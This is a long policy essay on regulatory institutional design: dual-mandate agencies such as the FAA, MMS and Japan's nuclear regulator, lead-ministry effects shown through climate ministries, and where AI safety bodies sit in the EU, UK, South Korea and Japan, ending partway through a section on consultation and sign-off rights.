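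The FAA had legal authority to delegate this work and practical reasons to do so. It had too few engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, and the people who had built a new design knew it best. Congress generally encouraged delegation because it saved public money and shortened certification. A law that pushed the FAA to delegate more took effect weeks before the first crash.

Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model and wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training. That gave it a reason to present the software as a minor addition to an existing system. A House committee that investigated the crashes concluded in 2020 that the arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

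Congress had removed promotion, or most of it, from the FAA's mandate, but the Boeing engineers who certified aircraft still faced the same conflict. They worked for the FAA on safety and for Boeing on everything else, and Boeing paid their salaries. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each employee chosen for this work and gave those employees more protection from interference. It kept letting manufacturers' employees do the work because the FAA would have needed thousands more specialists to do it itself.

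The 737 MAX case therefore mainly suggests that a regulator can depend on industry for information and skilled staff, whatever its legal mandate. It is only weak evidence that dual mandates are harmless.

### Offshore oil

Until 1982, the United States split responsibility for offshore drilling between two agencies. One leased the seabed to oil companies, and the other, the US Geological Survey, regulated their operations. The two agencies duplicated some work and overlooked other work. The Geological Survey, whose staff were mainly scientists, was also bad at collecting the royalties that companies owed the government.

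Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which leased the seabed, regulated the drilling and collected the money. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and the well spilled about 4.9 million barrels of oil. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up MMS because of its "three distinct and conflicting missions". By October 2011 it had been split into separate bodies for revenue, leasing and safety.

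Two official reports documented close ties between staff and the oil industry. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that employees in a royalty programme took gifts, meals and trips from oil companies. In 2010 a second report described inspectors in Louisiana who had gone hunting and fishing with people from the industry. One employee said that nearly all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms and "grew up in the same towns".

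*Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan's 2012 Harvard dissertation, found that MMS had kept its revenue division apart from its offshore division from the start. The two worked in different places, with different kinds of staff and poorly connected computer systems. Congress repeatedly criticised the revenue division and gave it more money at the expense of the offshore division, which won awards and received little criticism. This record fits badly with the simple account that MMS neglected safety to collect more oil money.

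If revenue collection had been crowding out safety, it would probably have thrived, but it did not. MMS instead seems to have faced a variant of the problem of invisible work. Oil spills were at historically low levels until the agency's last year, so Congress had no obvious reason to spend more on preventing them. Carrigan points out that a low number of spills is weak evidence about the risk of a rare, enormous one.

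The conflict between leasing and safety was more serious because the offshore division handled both. MMS scientists said managers routinely overruled them when their studies pointed to environmental risks. Carrigan traces much of the agency's behaviour to presidents, Congress and public opinion, which pushed for more domestic oil from the mid-1990s, though he doesn't clear MMS of neglecting safety. An agency with a narrower mandate would still have answered to the same politicians and public.

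Later events support him on this point. In 2016 the new safety bureau issued stricter rules on controlling wells. In 2019, under a president who wanted more drilling, it relaxed parts of them. The bureau had no leasing targets, but it was still part of the Interior Department.

### Nuclear power in Japan

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. After an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, critics blamed this arrangement for weak oversight. Prime Minister Naoto Kan called for separating the regulator from the ministry, and by August the government had a plan to place a new regulator under the Environment Ministry. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that the accident resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and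 the plant's owner.

Parliament then went further than the original plan. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012, is attached to the Environment Ministry, but its five commissioners decide independently. In 2013 it introduced stricter standards that reactors had to meet before they could run again. The first reactor restarted under them in August 2015. In November 2024 the authority refused permission for a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first refusal under these standards.

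This case is the clearest evidence in the group that an independent regulator can say no. But separation was only one cause. Much of the public had turned against nuclear power, and courts sometimes ordered reactors to stop, so even a less independent regulator would probably have been more careful than before.

The Japanese government also bypassed its nuclear regulator. After 2011, the reactor safety law limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years. In 2023 parliament moved this limit into the electricity business law, which the economy ministry administers, and let operators exclude some of the time a reactor had been shut down. One of the Nuclear Regulation Authority's five commissioners voted against the related safety rules. The authority still inspects old reactors and can stop unsafe ones, but the economy ministry now decides whether to extend their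 operating lives.

### How agencies with mixed roles perform

Four cases are too few to show whether mixing roles generally makes agencies worse. Carrigan compared 144 US federal agencies, using scores that the White House budget office gave their programmes between 2002 and 2008 for reaching their goals. The 38 agencies that ran both regulatory and other programmes averaged 47.9, against 56.9 for the rest. The gap hardly changed when he accounted for the agencies' funding, political leanings and parent departments.

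The scores came from a Republican administration, and conservative-leaning agencies did better on them. The comparison also covers only one point in time, so it can't show that splitting an agency would improve it. Politicians may give mixed roles to the agencies with the most difficult jobs.

In the 38 agencies with mixed roles, regulatory programmes scored 49.0 on average and other programmes 48.2. The two groups did about equally badly, which counts against the view that regulation loses out to promotion inside such agencies. Under the multitask model, the less measurable work should suffer more, but these scores may miss that effect because they depend on whether a programme can demonstrate results. The regulatory programmes also covered many subjects besides safety, and not all the other programmes promoted the industry being regulated.

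Unclear priorities explained a small part of the mixed agencies' poor performance. In these agencies, 29 per cent of staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32 per cent in other agencies. Accounting for this difference reduced the performance gap by 14 per cent.

Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or firms. This closely matches the position of an agency with a dual mandate. An agency that regulates drug companies and also runs a public laboratory may have a heavy workload, but it does not face the same conflict as one that has to help an oil company drill and then inspect the rig.

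He also warned that separating conflicting missions can cause coordination failures. *Clarity or collaboration* (Carrigan, 2018) uses a formal model to show that one agency with competing missions can do better than two agencies when the underlying tasks depend on each other. In the model, coordination matters most when confusion about priorities does the most damage, so the cases that seem to call most strongly for separation may also be the ones where losing coordination does the most harm.

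Suppose the government splits the illustrative office into separate promotion and safety offices with 50 staff-days each, and each spends 10 of them exchanging information that colleagues used to share informally. The real benefit is then √40 + √40, or about 12.6. This is more than the single office's 11.8 when safety's visibility was 0.2, but less than its 13.4 when visibility was 0.5. In this example, separation is better only if safety work is hard to see or the two offices have little information to exchange.

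Congress weighed a similar trade-off after the 2008 financial crisis, when critics wanted the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to stop supervising banks. They argued that the Fed cared more about monetary policy than supervision and might hide problems at banks that its own decisions had harmed. Its defenders replied that close knowledge of the banks helped it lend in an emergency and set interest rates. Congress let the Fed keep supervising banks and created a new vice chair to lead that work, but moved consumer protection into a separate bureau with its own director.

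### What separation protected

The clearest gain from separation was a group of specialists who no longer had to help the industry grow. In Japan, this led to decisions that the economy ministry would have found inconvenient, and the public could see who had made them. A regulator inside a ministry can be overruled in private. Separation was weaker at the FAA because Congress changed its legal purpose but left its organisation and working methods largely unchanged.

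The reforms left regulators dependent on the industry's knowledge and subject to politics. An elected government that wanted more drilling or more reactors could still openly and legally change the rules or move a decision to a friendlier ministry, and voters may have wanted it to. Separating promotion from regulation made such changes easier to notice and sometimes slower, which provided limited protection.

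It is uncertain how much separating promotion from regulation improved safety. All four reforms followed a disaster or years of strong criticism, when almost any agency would have become more careful for a while. Major accidents are also so rare that a few decades without one may reflect good regulation or luck. A fair test would need similar industries whose regulators kept a dual mandate and had no accident to draw attention to them, but people seldom study those cases.

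Boeing may be the most useful comparison for AI. Several governments have put their AI testing bodies inside economic ministries, such as the US centre in the Department of Commerce. Moving these bodies elsewhere would not give them the developers' models, computing power or engineers. A testing body that needs a company's permission to examine its model has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if promoting the AI industry is not part of its job.

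## Which ministry leads

In most governments, one ministry leads on each new law. It drafts the policy, runs the negotiations over it and controls its budget. When an economy or technology ministry leads on AI, safety is a secondary goal from the first draft.

### What a lead ministry controls

An economy ministry asked to prepare an AI law may choose most of its experts from AI companies, which its officials already know well. Those experts would have good data on costs and little on accidents, so they would probably estimate the cost of each safety duty closely and discuss accidents only in general terms. *Pigou in the 21st Century* (2021), an article on the economics of pricing pollution, describes a similar pattern in climate policy, where each sector's lobby groups concentrate on the ministry responsible for that sector.

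The lead ministry then writes the first draft. If that is the economy ministry, it can leave out compulsory safety tests without anyone's consent. An interior ministry that wants the tests has to persuade it to add a clause, show what the clause would cost and answer objections.

The lead ministry also controls the timetable, which adds to this advantage. If other ministries have two weeks to comment on 200 pages, a small safety team will raise only three or four points. The lead ministry can delay a bill for a year without ever deciding against it, and other ministries find it hard to object when there is no draft.

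Officials usually settle all but a few points before ministers meet, and the lead ministry describes the remaining points in the paper ministers receive. For example, ministers may argue about whether a fine should be 1 or 2 per cent of turnover when officials had already removed compulsory testing from the draft months earlier. After the law passes, the lead ministry usually requests the funding, hires the staff and decides how soon to punish violations.

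A simple bargaining model illustrates how much a ministry can gain by writing the first draft. In the model, the strictness of AI rules ranges from 0 (no duties) to 10. The economy ministry's ideal is 2 and the interior ministry's is 7, and each prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal. One ministry makes a proposal, and if the other refuses it, the existing law stays.

| Strictness of existing law | Result if the economy ministry drafts | Result if the interior ministry drafts |
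| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |

If there are no existing duties and the economy ministry drafts the law, it proposes its ideal of 2, and the interior ministry accepts because it prefers 2 to no law. If the interior ministry drafts, it can't get its ideal of 7, because the economy ministry would rather have no law. The strictest law the economy ministry will accept is 4, which is as far from its ideal as 0, or no law. The law is therefore twice as strict when the interior ministry drafts it, even though neither ministry's preferences have changed.

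In the model, if a fairly strict law already exists, it doesn't matter which ministry drafts, because each ministry refuses any change the other wants. This holds only if the second ministry has a veto. Many can only comment, in which case an economy ministry that leads can move the rules to 2 from either starting point.

### Countries that created climate ministries

Climate policy offers a rare chance to test whether it matters which ministry leads, because governments created climate ministries at different times and some never did. *Dedicated climate ministries help to reduce carbon emissions* (Limberg, Steinebach and Nyrup, 2024) compared countries that created one with countries that did not. According to King's College London's summary, *Dedicated climate ministry helps deliver emissions cuts* (2024), the study covered 169 countries from 2000 to 2021, 38 of which created a climate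 ministry at some point. A year after the ministry opened, carbon emissions were on average 0.36 tonnes per person lower than in countries without one, and after five years the difference was 1.06 tonnes. The world average is a little under 5 tonnes per person a year.

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes in emissions instead of levels, because countries with and without a ministry also differ in wealth, industry and much else. Suppose country A emits 9 tonnes per person before it creates a ministry and 8 afterwards, while country B, which never creates one, goes from 7 to 6.5 over the same years. A's emissions fell by 1 tonne and B's by half a tonne, so the estimated effect of the ministry is the difference, a reduction of half a tonne. The method removes the effects of lasting differences between the countries, such as A's cold winters,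 and of events that affect both equally, such as a rise in the oil price.

The method assumes that A's emissions would have changed as B's did if A had not created the ministry. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the two groups had similar emissions trends beforehand. King's College London reports no significant difference between them in the five years before a ministry opened. This is reassuring, but with only 38 countries, the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

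The check also can't rule out the effect of other changes made at the same time. Governments often create ministries just after an election, and a government that cares enough about the climate to create one will probably do other things about it too. These effects are hard to separate in Ireland. *Supplemental evidence on the impacts of climate framework laws* (Averchenkova, Higham and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with over 70 experts, several of whom credited Irish progress partly to the climate law. But the minister responsible for most of the sectors with emission ceilings was Eamon Ryan, the leader of the Green Party, who held the environment, climate, communications and transport portfolios. Interviewees in New Zealand had similar difficulty separating the effect of the climate law from that of James Shaw, the country's climate minister.

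We know little about why governments create these bodies. *Mapping and Analyzing the Institutionalization of Climate Action in Advanced Democracies* (Bach and Steinebach, 2026) proposes three explanations to test in 30 European countries: committed parties create them, countries that are struggling to cut emissions create them, or governments copy each other. The answer affects how to interpret the emissions result. If committed parties create the ministries, the estimate probably gives ministries credit that belongs to those parties. If struggling countries create them, their emissions may have been temporarily high and about to fall anyway. Copying would be the least worrying explanation, since it is less closely related to where a country's emissions were already heading.

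Measuring emissions in tonnes could also distort the comparison. A country that emits 10 tonnes per person can cut a tonne by reducing its emissions by a tenth, while a country that emits half a tonne can't cut that much at all. Many of the 131 countries that never had a ministry are poor. If ministries were more common in rich countries, part of a general decline in rich countries' emissions could be mistaken for an effect of the ministries.

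This doubt also applies to what may be the most useful finding for other policy fields. *Institutions and Climate Change*, a research review by Campos, Ginefra and colleagues (2026), reports that Limberg and his co-authors found that emissions fell by 0.15 to 0.20 tonnes per person a year in states with high administrative capacity, while the effect in low-capacity states was indistinguishable from zero. The obvious explanation is that a ministry needs competent staff and working inspectorates before its mandate can have any effect. However, high-capacity states are mostly rich, so a general decline in emissions across rich countries would produce the same pattern.

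The two summaries also describe the 1.06-tonne reduction differently. Campos and colleagues call it cumulative. If that means a sum over five years, the average is about 0.2 tonnes a year, and the gap must have shrunk after the first year. King's College London's wording suggests that annual emissions were 1.06 tonnes lower by the fifth year, which would mean the gap tripled. The cumulative reading fits better with the 0.15 to 0.20 tonnes found in high-capacity states, and it makes the effect much smaller.

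The countries that created climate ministries did not adopt significantly more climate policies than the others. Limberg and his colleagues concluded that the ministries mainly make existing measures work better. King's College London quotes them as saying that responsibility is often unclear when energy, environment and industry departments share it, and that a climate ministry can compel other departments to act. This explanation matches the finding on environmental integration, where routines and reporting were associated with results more often than laws were. But we would also see no significant difference in policies if the ministries had no effect and emissions fell because of a recession or the closure of old coal plants. A rise in policies would have given the researchers a visible link between the ministries and the fall in emissions.

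I would give the result moderate weight because the timing is suggestive and the check on earlier years came out well, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

A ministry is also easy to drop. By 2021, 8 of the 38 countries had dropped theirs.

### Larger data and ministry names

In *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions*, Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,917 policy instruments that 43 countries adopted between 2000 and 2022. They concluded that a dedicated energy or climate ministry amplifies the effect of a country's climate policies on emission intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output.

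Their coefficients support this less clearly than the conclusion suggests. The model predicts that a country with a ministry and no climate policies has an emission intensity about 4.6 per cent lower than the same country without a ministry. But each added policy was associated with a fall of about 0.11 per cent where there was no ministry, and only 0.025 per cent where there was one. The ministry's advantage therefore shrinks as policies accumulate, to about 1.4 per cent at 39 policies, the sample average, and to zero at about 56.

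Diminishing returns could explain this, if countries with ministries had already used the policies that cut emissions most cheaply. The variable also combines climate ministries with energy ministries, many of which exist mainly to secure fuel supplies. The team says its models cannot establish cause. Together with the 2024 study, the data suggest that ministries are associated with lower emissions, but it remains doubtful that ministries make each policy stronger.

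Ministry names are an easier way to see which aims a government groups together. Tosun (2018), in *Investigating ministry names for comparative policy analysis*, found that countries with both "energy" and "economy" in a ministry's name adopted renewable energy targets faster. Combining "economy" with "climate" or "environment" was also associated with faster adoption, but that result was not statistically significant. The energy finding suggests that an economic ministry does not always hold back an added goal. However, renewable energy is an easy case because it is an industry, so an economy ministry can support it without giving up anything. Adopting a target is also weak evidence of what the ministry did next.

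In *Energy Policy Integration Through Ministerial Design*, Mišić and Schulze studied 50 democracies from 2007 to 2017 and found that governments increasingly combined energy with climate or environment in ministry names. They interpret this as growing commitment to integrating these policy areas. But a ministry is easy to rename, and it may keep its old staff and budget.

### Who holds the money

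Germany tried to make every federal ministry a lead ministry for the climate. Its climate law, as amended in 2021, made each one responsible for its own sector's emissions. If a sector exceeded its annual limit, its ministry had to present an immediate programme to correct this. *Impacts of climate framework laws* (Averchenkova, Higham and colleagues, 2024) found that this made it easier to see who was responsible, but that progress varied widely between sectors. The Climate Cabinet, a committee of ministers, had helped to prepare the law in 2019 and then lapsed. One German official told the researchers that the arrangement "doesn't solve the problem with those [ministries] who are difficult".

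Campos and colleagues go further, writing that German economic ministries use their control of the budget to override climate goals and that the climate bodies have no authority to stop them. They cite Averchenkova and colleagues, whose account of Germany puts more emphasis on the ministries' independence and the weak central coordination between them. The budget claim is plausible and describes the kind of control a lead ministry has, but it is a short statement in a review and is weak evidence on its own.

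Better evidence on budgets comes from New Zealand, where an official told the researchers that agencies could ask for money by citing a commitment the government had made in law. Another interviewee said that department heads with limited budgets first ask what the law requires them to do. A legal duty can therefore help a secondary goal compete for money even when another ministry controls the process.

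In 2025 Germany made the environment ministry solely responsible for climate action. Table.Media's *Government formation* (2025) reported that this strengthened the ministry but took pressure off the others. The transport and housing ministries, which control many of the measures, therefore have less reason to act.

In Norway, too, a ministry can lead on a goal in name without controlling the decisions that determine whether the country meets it. The climate department coordinates national policy, but sections of its own ministry and other ministries share responsibility for most measures, according to the Norwegian government's *Department for Climate Change*. The Office of the Auditor General of Norway, in *The authorities' governance and coordination to achieve the climate targets*, found no plan showing which ministries had to develop new measures, or when.

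### Where AI safety sits

The EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan have given the lead on AI to bodies that exist mainly to promote technology or coordinate national strategy.

The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology. Some of its units handle safety and compliance, and others support research and innovation. Under the AI Act, the office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and seek fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for those fines. The same department prepared the proposal that led to the July 2026 postponement of the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

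In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promotes the AI industry and also contains the government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to demand access.

The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In that July's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for parliament, ministers said they would seek to establish appropriate legislation but did not list an AI bill. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make voluntary testing agreements binding and to give the institute independence from ministers.

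British newspapers reported in February 2025 that the government had delayed its AI bill to stay in line with the new US administration, and in June that Technology Secretary Peter Kyle wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. By the end of 2025 the government had still not published one. Parliament had no chance to vote on the delay because the department that would have drafted the bill did not introduce it.

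South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT leads on the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024 and which took effect on 22 January 2026. The act supports AI research, data centres and companies, and requires firms to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce risks. Operators of "high-impact" systems, in fields such as health care and hiring, have further duties.

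The ministry can fine a firm up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a local representative when required, or disobeying an order to correct a violation. A developer that neglects its risk assessment therefore faces a fine only if it also ignores such an order. The EU's €15 million figure is about 800 times the ministry's maximum.

The ministry also announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year, until January 2027 at the earliest. In 2025 a member of the National Assembly had proposed postponing the regulatory duties themselves by three years, but the assembly did not pass the proposal before the act took effect, so the duties apply. The ministry could suspend the fines without the assembly because it decides how to enforce the law.

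Japan put its prime minister in charge of AI policy, as head of an AI Strategy Headquarters that includes all cabinet ministers. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the headquarters began work that September. The act lets the government investigate harm from AI and give companies guidance. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the act contains no fines. Older laws, including those on privacy and copyright, still apply. The cabinet adopted the first national AI plan under the act in December 2025. Japan's AI Safety Institute is part of an agency under the economy ministry.

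The table below shows the four arrangements, with the date of the latest change in each.

| Government | Lead body | Main purpose | Safety powers | What has yielded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | AI Office, in the Commission's digital department | Digital policy and technology | Information demands, model evaluations, large fines | High-risk duties moved to December 2027 and August 2028 (July 2026) |
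| UK | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Research, innovation and growth | Testing by agreement; no frontier AI statute | Promised bill still unpublished (end of 2025) |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Research and digital industry | Investigations, correction orders, fines up to 30 million won | Fines suspended for at least a year (January 2026) |
| Japan | AI Strategy Headquarters, led by the prime minister | National AI strategy | Investigations and guidance, no fines | No binding duties to relax; the act omitted penalties (May 2025) |

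### What the lead ministry explains

All four governments chose lead bodies with similar main purposes, so those purposes can't explain why the governments' safety powers range from strong to almost none. The EU can fine a developer millions of euros, while Britain can't compel one to hand over a model.

Which ministry leads does not explain why a government's policy changes over time. The European Commission's digital department drafted the AI Act in 2021 and also prepared the 2025 proposal to loosen it. The British technology department promised a bill and then delayed it. In both cases, political priorities changed while the same department remained in charge.

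The lead ministry does seem to affect how a safety mandate gives way. The Korean ministry announced a grace period, and the British one held back a draft. Neither step needed a vote, whereas the EU had to amend a law to change its dates. A lead ministry has the most freedom over matters that the law leaves to it, and on those matters outsiders find it hardest to see that there was a conflict and who decided it.

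In February 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot app in South Korea after the Personal Information Protection Commission raised privacy problems. The commission, whose main purpose is protection, acted within weeks of the app becoming popular. South Korea's science ministry, whose main purpose is promotion, suspended fines when its own law began. The cases also differ because the commission was applying an established privacy law to a foreign company, while the ministry was introducing new duties for domestic as well as foreign firms. Still, the contrast is what we would expect if a body's main purpose affects how quickly it uses its powers. Control is also a main purpose of China's internet regulator, which reviews chatbots before their public release, though much of what it controls is political content.

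A lead body needs a protective purpose as well as a powerful leader. SGI's *Effective Climate Action* (2024), an assessment of national climate policies, reports that a Danish green committee gained credibility from being led by the finance minister. Japan's headquarters has an even more senior leader, the prime minister, who can settle disputes between the economy ministry and any other. But the prime minister's plan aims to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, and the act gives the headquarters no power stronger than guidance when a company refuses to cooperate.

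## Committees, impact assessments and sign-off rights

A government that leaves AI policy with an economic ministry can still give other bodies a say in it. It can require the ministry to share information with them, sit with them on a committee, publish an assessment of its plans or ask a specialist agency for advice. It can also give that agency a sign-off right, the power to block a decision or attach conditions to it. The table lists these devices from least to most binding on the lead ministry.

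| Device | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information sharing | Drafts, data and warnings | Officials in other ministries who know about a conflict | The lead ministry chooses what to send and when |
| Joint committee | Officials or ministers from several departments | Agreed papers and plans | Members defend their own departments, and work stalls when leaders lose interest |
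| Required assessment | Estimates of a proposal's effects | A document, and sometimes a changed proposal | The ministry judges its own plan, and effects that are hard to count drop out |
| Duty to consult | A specialist agency's advice | A reply, and sometimes conditions | The lead ministry can reject the advice |
| Sign-off right | A specialist agency's finding under a legal standard | Approval, conditions or refusal | The agency lacks staff or political support, or politicians grant an exemption |

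The steps overlap. As Biber points out, a US court is more likely to overturn a decision that an expert agency has criticised, so a ministry may have reason to follow advice it is free to reject.

### The Cardiff process

The EU tried the softer devices on a large scale from 1998. The Amsterdam Treaty had just given more prominence to the duty to integrate environmental aims into other policies, and in December 1997, on Sweden's initiative, EU leaders asked the Commission how to carry it out. The Council of member governments meets in formations by policy area, such as the Transport Council for transport ministers and the Ecofin Council for finance ministers. At their Cardiff summit in June 1998, EU leaders asked these formations to write strategies for building environmental aims into their own policies. They named three to go first, and two later summits added six more.

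| Summit | Formations asked, with Kraemer's rating out of five stars |
| --- | --- |
| Cardiff, June 1998 | Transport (4), Energy (3½), Agriculture (3) |
| Vienna, December 1998 | Development (3½), Industry (2), Internal Market (1) |
| Cologne, June 1999 | Fisheries (2), Ecofin (1½), General Affairs (no rating) |

The ratings come from *Results of the "Cardiff-Processes"*, Kraemer's assessment for the German environment ministry of what the Councils had produced by the end of 2000. The formations that started early generally did better. But transport, energy and agriculture ministers had also faced environmental demands for years, so the extra time may not be the reason.

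In a study for the British government, *The Effectiveness of EU Council Integration Strategies*, Fergusson, Coffey and colleagues (2001) analysed all nine efforts and interviewed more than fifty participants and observers. No Council had used the available scientific data when writing its strategy. None had set environmental targets, although the leaders had suggested it, and few of the measures were new. The two evaluations largely agree, but Kraemer worked on both, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

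Kraemer thought the Internal Market and Ecofin reports contained measures likely to harm environmental policy. Asking a department to reconcile its work with a new goal carries this risk because it gives the department an official occasion to set out how the new goal should adapt to the old one.

The leaders wanted complete strategies by their Göteborg summit in June 2001, where they planned to review the whole process. The review did not take place, largely because the last three formations had not finished, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The Future of the Cardiff process*. The leaders moved the deadline to their Barcelona summit in March 2002. For that meeting the finance ministers' advisers wrote seven pages, mostly about what member states rather than the EU should do, and the summit noted the report without further comment. The conclusions of the other five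 summits after Göteborg did not mention the process. Around the end of 2002 the fisheries ministers still had not published a strategy.

The process depended on which government was chairing the Council, a role that rotates among member states every six months. The United Kingdom, Austria, Germany, Finland and Sweden pushed it forward when they held the chair between 1998 and mid-2001, and it lost momentum when Sweden's turn ended. Denmark tried to revive the transport strategy with an ambitious draft in the summer of 2002. Officials then cut many of its demands, reportedly on the advice of the Council's lawyers, although the text was not binding. Ministers restored some of the more important ones that December. Jordan and Lenschow's explanation, the shift from centre-left to centre-right governments, fits this account, because elections change who sits in the Council as well as who chairs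 it.

Meanwhile, competitiveness had become a rival programme. In Lisbon in March 2000, the leaders had adopted a plan to make the EU the world's most competitive economy within ten years. In June 2002 the industry and energy ministers, in a text on sustainable development, discussed how environmental policy should fit the needs of the economy and warned that environmental laws should not hamper European industry. They could do this because the leaders had never made clear whether the strategies should put the environment first or trade it off against economic aims. Oddly, when the leaders asked every Council formation to take account of the EU's latest environmental programme, only the new Competitiveness Council responded explicitly. It promised an updated strategy by the end of 2003.

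The process had some lasting results. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency credits it with new environmental units and procedures in the Commission and the member states, and with a better understanding of environmental problems among ministers who had seldom had to discuss them. The most results came in transport. An expert group included one transport and one environment specialist from each country, though Fergusson and colleagues trace that group to an earlier initiative. The European Environment Agency also began publishing indicators of transport's environmental effects. Yet the Commission's main transport plan of 2001 mentioned those indicators only once, in a footnote, and the agency concluded in its 2002 edition that transport was becoming less sustainable.

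No one in the Cardiff process could send a weak strategy back. Each Council wrote its own, chose what to include and faced no consequence for leaving things out. Both evaluations proposed a permanent committee to review the strategies, and Kraemer thought this committee might eventually set minimum requirements. All three accounts come from work for environment ministries or agencies, which had an interest in the process continuing, so the accounts' criticism of its results is more convincing than their praise.

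### Impact assessments in both directions

An impact assessment makes a ministry consider certain effects before it acts, and its influence depends on which effects it covers. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 made agencies describe the environmental damage their actions would cause. Since the early 1980s, presidents have also made agencies compare the costs and benefits of new regulations and send the drafts to the White House budget office for review. This review adds economic efficiency to the goals of agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whereas the 1969 act added environmental protection to the goals of agencies with other missions.

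This review had a large effect on agencies' rules. According to Biber, budget officials in August 1983 could not name any rule that an agency had issued over their objections. Three years later they could name six, each backed by a court deadline or the White House. The budget office had no formal veto at the time, but it also reviewed every agency's budget requests and spoke for the president. After the EPA issued one rule over its objections, a budget official reportedly telephoned to say that "there was a price to pay". President Clinton relied less on such pressure, but almost half of the rules reviewed under him still changed. Between 1998 and 2000, nearly 90 per cent of the EPA's did.

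The budget office ordinarily did not review rules that relaxed or postponed requirements. A review that examines only new burdens can push policy only toward weaker requirements, however good its economics. Congress created the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, in 1969 to improve the environmental record of the whole government. The council had far less effect, which Biber attributes to presidents' lack of interest.

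The European Commission's impact assessments have long covered economic, social and environmental effects. In 2023 the Commission added a competitiveness check, in which officials estimate how a proposal would affect European firms' costs and their position against foreign rivals. The check can expose a badly designed rule, but it can also bias the assessment against safety rules, because their benefits are harder to measure.

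Suppose, using invented numbers, that compulsory safety tests would cost AI developers €40 million a year and make a €1 billion accident less likely. The rule passes a cost-benefit test if the tests cut the yearly chance of the accident by 6 percentage points, which saves €60 million a year on average, but fails if they cut it by 2 points, which saves €20 million. Developers can supply the cost figure from their accounts, but if the accident has never happened, officials have no record from which to tell whether the reduction would be 2 points or 6. If they leave the benefit out of the assessment, it in effect counts as zero and the rule fails.

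A government that requires an economic assessment of proposed safety rules could also require its economy ministry to estimate the added risk before the government subsidises a data centre or postpones a safety rule. Otherwise, assessments add work only for people who want protection.

### Advice on hydropower licences

The clearest test of a duty to consult comes from hydropower licensing in the United States. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses private and local hydropower dams. It was legally required to weigh environmental protection along with power, but for decades it prioritised approving and renewing licences quickly. In 1986 Congress passed the Electric Consumers Protection Act, which required FERC to consider the recommendations of federal and state fish and wildlife agencies more seriously.

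In *Public Agencies as Lobbyists* (2005), J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman treated the wildlife agencies as lobbyists inside government that Congress had directed to press a neglected interest on the agency that decides. According to Biber, their statistical analysis showed that FERC consistently attached more environmental conditions to licences after 1986, and that the increase was associated with more participation by the wildlife agencies.

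Two other studies support them. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001) examined 933 recommendations by wildlife agencies on 72 dams that FERC relicensed between 1980 and 1996. It found that the 1986 act substantially altered FERC's decisions, whereas the arrival of the Clinton administration had a mixed effect. *Balancing Environmental Protection and Energy Production in the Federal Hydropower Licensing Process* covered nearly 500 licences from 1983 to 2005 and found that legislative and institutional constraints had by far the largest influence. A change in the law therefore seems to have mattered more than a change of president, which is encouraging because it suggests that safeguards written into law may survive an election.

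It is hard to tell how much of this was due to advice alone. DeShazo and Freeman left lawsuits out of their analysis, so some of the effect may come from FERC's fear of losing in court. Some departments also have a real sign-off right over certain dams. Under the statute on govinfo, a licence on a federal reservation must contain whatever conditions the department in charge of the land deems necessary to protect it. FERC may have listened more carefully to agencies that could sometimes give it orders. In 2005 Congress helped licence applicants by letting any party demand a trial-type hearing on the facts behind such conditions and propose alternatives that cost less or allow more power generation, according to the Hydropower Reform Coalition's *Federal Power Act*.

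Advisers can also hold back criticism. Biber cites evidence that the EPA was reluctant to criticise other agencies' impact statements harshly. The geographer Gilbert White noticed in 1972 that agencies reviewing one another's water projects had soon reached compromises that hid their main disagreements. An AI testing institute funded by a technology ministry would have a stronger reason than these agencies to keep its advice mild.

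### Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 gives wildlife agencies nearly a full sign-off right. Under section 7, a federal agency must ensure that anything it builds, funds or permits is unlikely to jeopardise a listed species or ruin its critical habitat. If a project may affect a species, the agency must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service. If the wildlife agency expects harm, it starts a formal consultation and writes an opinion, normally within 135 days. If it finds that the project is likely to jeopardise the species, it must look for affordable, technically feasible alternatives. If there are none, the project cannot legally go ahead unless a committee of senior officials, nicknamed the "God Squad", exempts it.

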